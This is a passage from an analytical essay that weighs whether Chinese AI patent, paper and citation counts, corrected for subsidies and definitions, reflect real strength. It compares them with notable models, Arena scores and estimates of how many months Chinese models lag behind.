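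The choice of patents may even bias the comparison against China. *Creating the China Patent Dataset* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2024) included applications that the office never granted. If the later paper did the same, it compared a Chinese sample containing many failed applications with American patents that had passed examination. But its main result combines the critical technologies, so it does not establish the quality of AI patents in particular.

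### Many patents, fewer important ones

Boeing and colleagues studied invention patent applications in all fields from 1985 to 2019. In the 2024 version of their study, they used a language model to compare the meaning of abstracts, and found that the average importance of Chinese patents fell from 2002 to 2010 and then rose. Private Chinese firms contributed most to the rise. Patents from overseas applicants accounted for nearly half of the fall, so the pattern is not simply a recovery from the worst years of subsidised patenting.

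The May 2025 revision of *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* replaced that measure. The new measure estimates how much each patent helps explain the direction its field moved, accounting for similar patents filed in the same year. Some patents point in that direction and others away from it, so the average is always close to zero and cannot show whether quality rose or fell. The 2024 finding of a decline and recovery should therefore carry little weight.

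Under the new measure, the important patents became less important over time. Boeing and colleagues link this to slower technical change and to crowding. The average patent had about 100 others in its narrow technical class in 2005 and about seven times as many by 2019. The number of breakthrough patents kept growing, but more slowly after 2005. American patenting also became more crowded and less innovative, so subsidies are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

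The revision also compares patents with the performance of industrial firms from 1998 to 2007. Each additional patent in the top 2 percent for importance was associated with about 0.4 percent higher productivity. After Boeing and colleagues controlled for important and highly cited patents, firms with more active patents were not more productive. Chinese patents therefore contained real information about a firm's technical strength, but the raw count was a poor measure of it.

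### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can accept much of this and still doubt that patents show technological leadership. Dan Wang, a China analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Osmonbekov in August 2026 that Chinese university patents are seldom commercialised and that few are filed overseas. Wang expected China to narrow the gap in patent indicators "but not in overall technological leadership". Wang gave no figures, but universities hold more than a quarter of China's critical-technology patents, compared with 3.3 percent in the United States, so weak university patents would affect the overall quality of these patents far more in China.

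The research on patent text doesn't test Wang's point about commercial use, since a patent can describe a new technique that no company ever adopts. Private firms cite university patents at a low rate, which gives his objection some support. But Boeing and colleagues found that universities and state-owned firms produced more than their share of breakthrough patents. Both findings can be true if universities produce some excellent research along with many patents that companies have no use for.

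Overseas filings provide some evidence specific to AI. HKUST IEMS's *Radical Novelties in Critical Technologies* examines patents filed from 2019 at the US and European offices and through the international system, which excludes patents filed only in China. Portulans Institute's *China's Critical Technology Surge* (2025) cites related work by García Herrero and colleagues, in which China accounted for over 40 percent of the combined Chinese, US and EU total of radical novelties in computer vision for surveillance and in autonomous systems. China was already strong in these areas, so the figure is little evidence of its strength in AI as a whole. But patents filed at home for a subsidy cannot easily explain it.

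Wang called decentralised networks of universities, suppliers and state-owned firms "the real base for China's technological upgrading", and thought sanctions on a few famous companies would not stop it. His complaint about unused university patents is closer to Ding's 2023 argument about diffusion than to the claim that the patents are worthless.

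## What patents, papers and models show in 2026

China received about six times as many AI patents as the United States in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of the annual report Ding used, puts China's share of the world's 131,121 AI patent grants that year at 74.2 percent. The US share was 12.1 percent, down from a peak of 42.8 percent in 2015. China's lead is now large enough to test both sides' arguments more severely than the 2019 figures did.

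### How much subsidies can explain

The table uses several estimates of how much subsidies raised patent counts to calculate what China's 2024 total would have been without them. If subsidies raised the count by 30 percent, for example, dividing the total by 1.3 gives the count without them. The first two estimates come from the draft and published versions of Dang and Motohashi's study. The 58 percent figure is Lin and colleagues' estimate of the effect on patent grants ten years after a province began its programme.

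| Assumed effect of subsidies | Chinese AI grants, 2024 | Chinese grants per American grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97,990 | 6.2 |
| 20 percent | 81,700 | 5.1 |
| 30 percent | 75,400 | 4.7 |
| 58 percent | 62,000 | 3.9 |

The American total here is 15,920, from Stanford HAI's chart. The accompanying text gives 15,290, which is probably a misprint because it doesn't fit the 12.1 percent share.

China's lead would disappear only if about five in six of the Chinese patents would not exist without subsidies, and every estimate is far below that. But the estimates all cover patents in every field, filed no later than 2010, so the effect on AI patents could be different. It could be larger because the estimates mostly miss other incentives, such as the InnoCom tax cut and promotion at universities. It could be smaller because CNIPA turned against application subsidies in January 2021, and some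 of the patents granted in 2024 were filed after that. Subsidies probably explain part of China's lead, but they could explain most of it only if their effect were far stronger than anyone has measured.

### What counts as an AI patent

The definition of an AI patent matters more than the correction for subsidies. Using their own classifiers, Fang and colleagues counted 183,302 Chinese AI patent grants in 2023 and 48,197 American ones, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. Their count for China alone is about 50 percent higher than the world total of about 121,000 implied by Stanford HAI's figures for that year.

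One subfield of the broad definition, planning, covers about 14 percent of all patents. Under this definition, AI makes up about the same share of patents in China and the United States, so China's lead in AI patents reflects its lead in patents of every kind. China granted 895,488 invention patents in 2023 and the United States granted 227,499 of the equivalent type, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. Stanford HAI's ratio of 6 to 1 for AI patents would instead suggest that AI makes up a larger share of patents in China than in the United States. Researchers can't use the counts to determine whether it does until they agree on what qualifies as an AI patent.

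Fang and colleagues also count patents by the office that granted them, so their American total includes inventions by Samsung, Canon and Sony. The number from American companies is lower.

The gap between China and the United States is much smaller in AI patent grants per person than in total grants. In 2024, China had 7.0 grants per 100,000 people and the United States had 4.7. South Korea had 14.3 and Luxembourg had 12.3, although few people would consider Luxembourg ahead of China or the United States in AI.

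### Whether quality reverses the ranking

The United States ranks first by citations. American patents received 51.9 percent of all forward citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8 percent. Stanford HAI contrasts the American figure with the country's 12.1 percent share of grants. Those numbers would mean that the average American patent gets about 11 times as many citations as the average Chinese one.

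That comparison is misleading because the 12.1 percent is for 2024 alone, while most citations go to older patents, from years when the American share was much larger. Fang and colleagues counted 659,504 American AI patents and 651,629 Chinese ones from 2010 to 2023. On those totals, an American patent gets about 1.7 times as many citations as a Chinese one. This figure is rough because it combines two definitions of AI, and American patents have had longer on average to collect citations. But it suggests that the gap in quality is far smaller than it looks from the headline numbers.

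The share of patents that have never been cited is a better comparison, because Stanford HAI tracks it by years since publication. Ten years after publication, 19 percent of American AI patents remain uncited, compared with 44 percent of Chinese, 42 percent of South Korean, 35 percent of European and 32 percent of Japanese ones. The American share is well below all the others, so Chinese subsidies are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the United States and China. Only patents published by about 2014 have a full ten-year record, so these figures are weak evidence about China's recent work.

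Part of the explanation may be home bias, the tendency of patents to cite others from their own country. Home bias favours countries whose patents contain many references. Suppose two countries produce equal numbers of equally good patents, and each gives 80 percent of its references to domestic ones. If patents in the first country list 20 references each and those in the second list 5, the first country's patents will receive 17 citations each and the second's 8. American applicants must disclose any relevant earlier work they know of, so their patents tend to have long reference lists. The rapid growth of Chinese patenting, by contrast, favours China, because it creates more Chinese patents that can cite earlier Chinese ones.

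Reference lists may also explain why two sources seem to disagree about whether American or Chinese inventors draw more on the other's work. According to Stanford HAI, American filings cite Chinese patents frequently, while Chinese filings cite American patents far less. Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American work than the reverse. These findings could both be right if American patents make more citations overall. For example, if American patents made 2,000 citations, 100 of them to Chinese patents, and Chinese patents made 300, 60 of them to American patents, the American patents would make more cross-border citations. But those citations would be only 5 percent of the American total, compared with 20 percent of the Chinese total.

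Fang and colleagues' ratio of foreign to domestic citations is the better measure of dependence, because long reference lists don't distort it. Stanford HAI describes the citation flows without giving figures, and may also have confused the citing country with the cited one.

Foreign filings give a different ranking from citations, though the figures cover all fields, not just AI. Chinese applicants filed 49,740 invention applications in the United States in 2023, while American applicants filed 40,380 in China, according to China IPR. China's lead shrinks to about 1.2 to 1 by this more selective measure.

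The comparison has its own biases. The American market attracts exporters, and some of the Chinese applications may come from foreign-owned companies doing research in China. The comparison also leaves out each country's filings in Europe, Japan and elsewhere. Still, applicants in China file so many patents that even the small share they file in the United States is a large number.

### Papers

China also leads in AI papers, with 17.8 percent of publications in 2024, compared with 11.1 percent for Europe and 7.3 percent for the United States. But Stanford HAI could not identify a country for 39.3 percent of papers. That share had jumped, probably because of missing data. The American share fell by three percentage points in the same year, which may be partly because some American papers were counted as having no known country.

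If the unidentified papers were distributed like the rest, China's share would be about 29 percent and the American share 12 percent. The United States would lead only if more than a quarter of the unidentified papers were American and none were Chinese, which is very unlikely. The database also covers only papers in English, so it probably understates China's total output.

In 2019, Ding could point out that China led in papers but had a weaker citation record. China now also leads in total citations, with 20.6 percent in 2024, compared with 19.5 percent for Europe and 12.6 percent for the United States. It leads because it publishes more papers; the average American paper still received about 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese one, and European papers did about as well as American ones.

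Incentives may have inflated paper counts, much as they did patent counts. Many Chinese universities paid researchers cash bonuses for papers in international journals until the government moved against the practice in 2020. The 2024 papers came four years later, so the bonuses are unlikely to explain much of China's current lead, although researchers still have career reasons to publish often.

Researchers' tendency to cite work from their own country probably helps China more in paper citations than in patent citations. Reference lists in scientific papers don't differ between countries the way patent references do, so the country with the most authors gains the most from this bias. Counting only citations from abroad would remove the advantage, but Stanford HAI's totals include domestic ones.

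Publishing many weak papers does not help a country much in a ranking of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. The number with American authors fell from 64 in 2021 to 46 in 2024, while the number with Chinese authors rose from 33 to 41. Hong Kong, which has a separate entry, had 15 in 2024. A paper with authors in several countries counts once for each, so these numbers can't be added. The 2024 list may change as citations accumulate, and home bias could affect this ranking too. Even so, the rise is good evidence that China's best AI research has become much more influential, and patent subsidies cannot account for it.

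Some of the American decline in papers may reflect secrecy rather than weaker research. Leading American developers now publish less about how they build their systems. The number of top-100 papers from companies fell from 17 in 2021 to 6 in 2024, even though companies produced more than 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025.

### Working systems

The largest holders of AI patents are mostly not the developers of the best-known models. The table compares some of the leading patent holders in Fang and colleagues' rankings, which run to 2023, with the developers that released the largest number of notable models in 2025. The research group Epoch AI selects notable models by hand for reasons such as record performance, historical importance or many citations.

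| | Leading holders of AI patents | Notable models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, State Grid, Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University | Alibaba 11, DeepSeek 4, Tsinghua University 4, ByteDance 3, Moonshot AI 3, Z.ai 3 |
| United States | IBM, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Intel | OpenAI 19, Google 12, Anthropic 7, xAI 5, Meta 3 |

Only Google and Tsinghua appear in both columns. Baidu released one notable model in 2025, and IBM, Microsoft, Tencent, Huawei and State Grid are not among the 20 developers that Stanford HAI lists. Timing explains some of the mismatch, since a young company such as DeepSeek had little time to obtain patents by 2023. A power company like State Grid may also patent ways of using AI in its equipment without training a leading model. Such patents may be a sign of diffusion, which Ding thought was a weakness of China's, but they are weak evidence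 of who builds the most capable systems.

American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations released 30, the reverse of the ranking for patents. This count is also flawed, because deciding which models are notable takes judgement, and a developer that releases many versions of a model can score higher than one that releases a single better model.

Direct tests of performance are more informative. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, the top American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the top Chinese model had 1,464, according to Stanford HAI. Arena's scale converts a difference in points into a chance of winning:

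chance that the leader wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

In a direct comparison, people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts the American lead in March at 2.7 percent. That matches the difference in points, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the lead to 1.6 percent without changing how often either model won.

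Other researchers measure how long Chinese developers take to match American ones. Epoch AI combined results from many tests, running to about the end of 2025, and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. The agency thought the gap was widening, but The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed to independent measurements in which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

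Estimates from autumn 2026 are somewhat lower. In October, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap was two to three months. DeepSeek's researchers estimated that month that they were roughly three to six months behind, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The DeepSeek estimate is probably more useful, because it was an internal assessment and the company had little reason to overstate its progress. But it covers one developer, and the public knows of it only through press reports. A lag of between three and eight months fits most of the evidence.

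The lag could soon grow. DeepSeek's researchers thought their lag might reach nine months if they lost all access to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that American companies' defences against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model. A US rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that overseas computing power altogether.

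If Chinese developers also owe part of their performance to distilling American models, a small gap between the two countries' models overstates how well China could do alone. Matching a rival within months still takes considerable skill, and developers elsewhere have chosen to use the Chinese models. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to early October on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Someone relying on patent and paper counts would have learned little about the model gap, distillation, the use of Chinese models elsewhere or China's dependence on foreign chips.

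### Why a bad gauge is not a low estimate

Proof that subsidies inflated China's patent counts removes one reason to think China is strong in AI, but it isn't evidence that China is weak. Someone who believed China led in AI only because of its patent count should give up that belief, but someone who judged China by its models has no reason to change their mind, because worthless patents don't affect how well the models perform.
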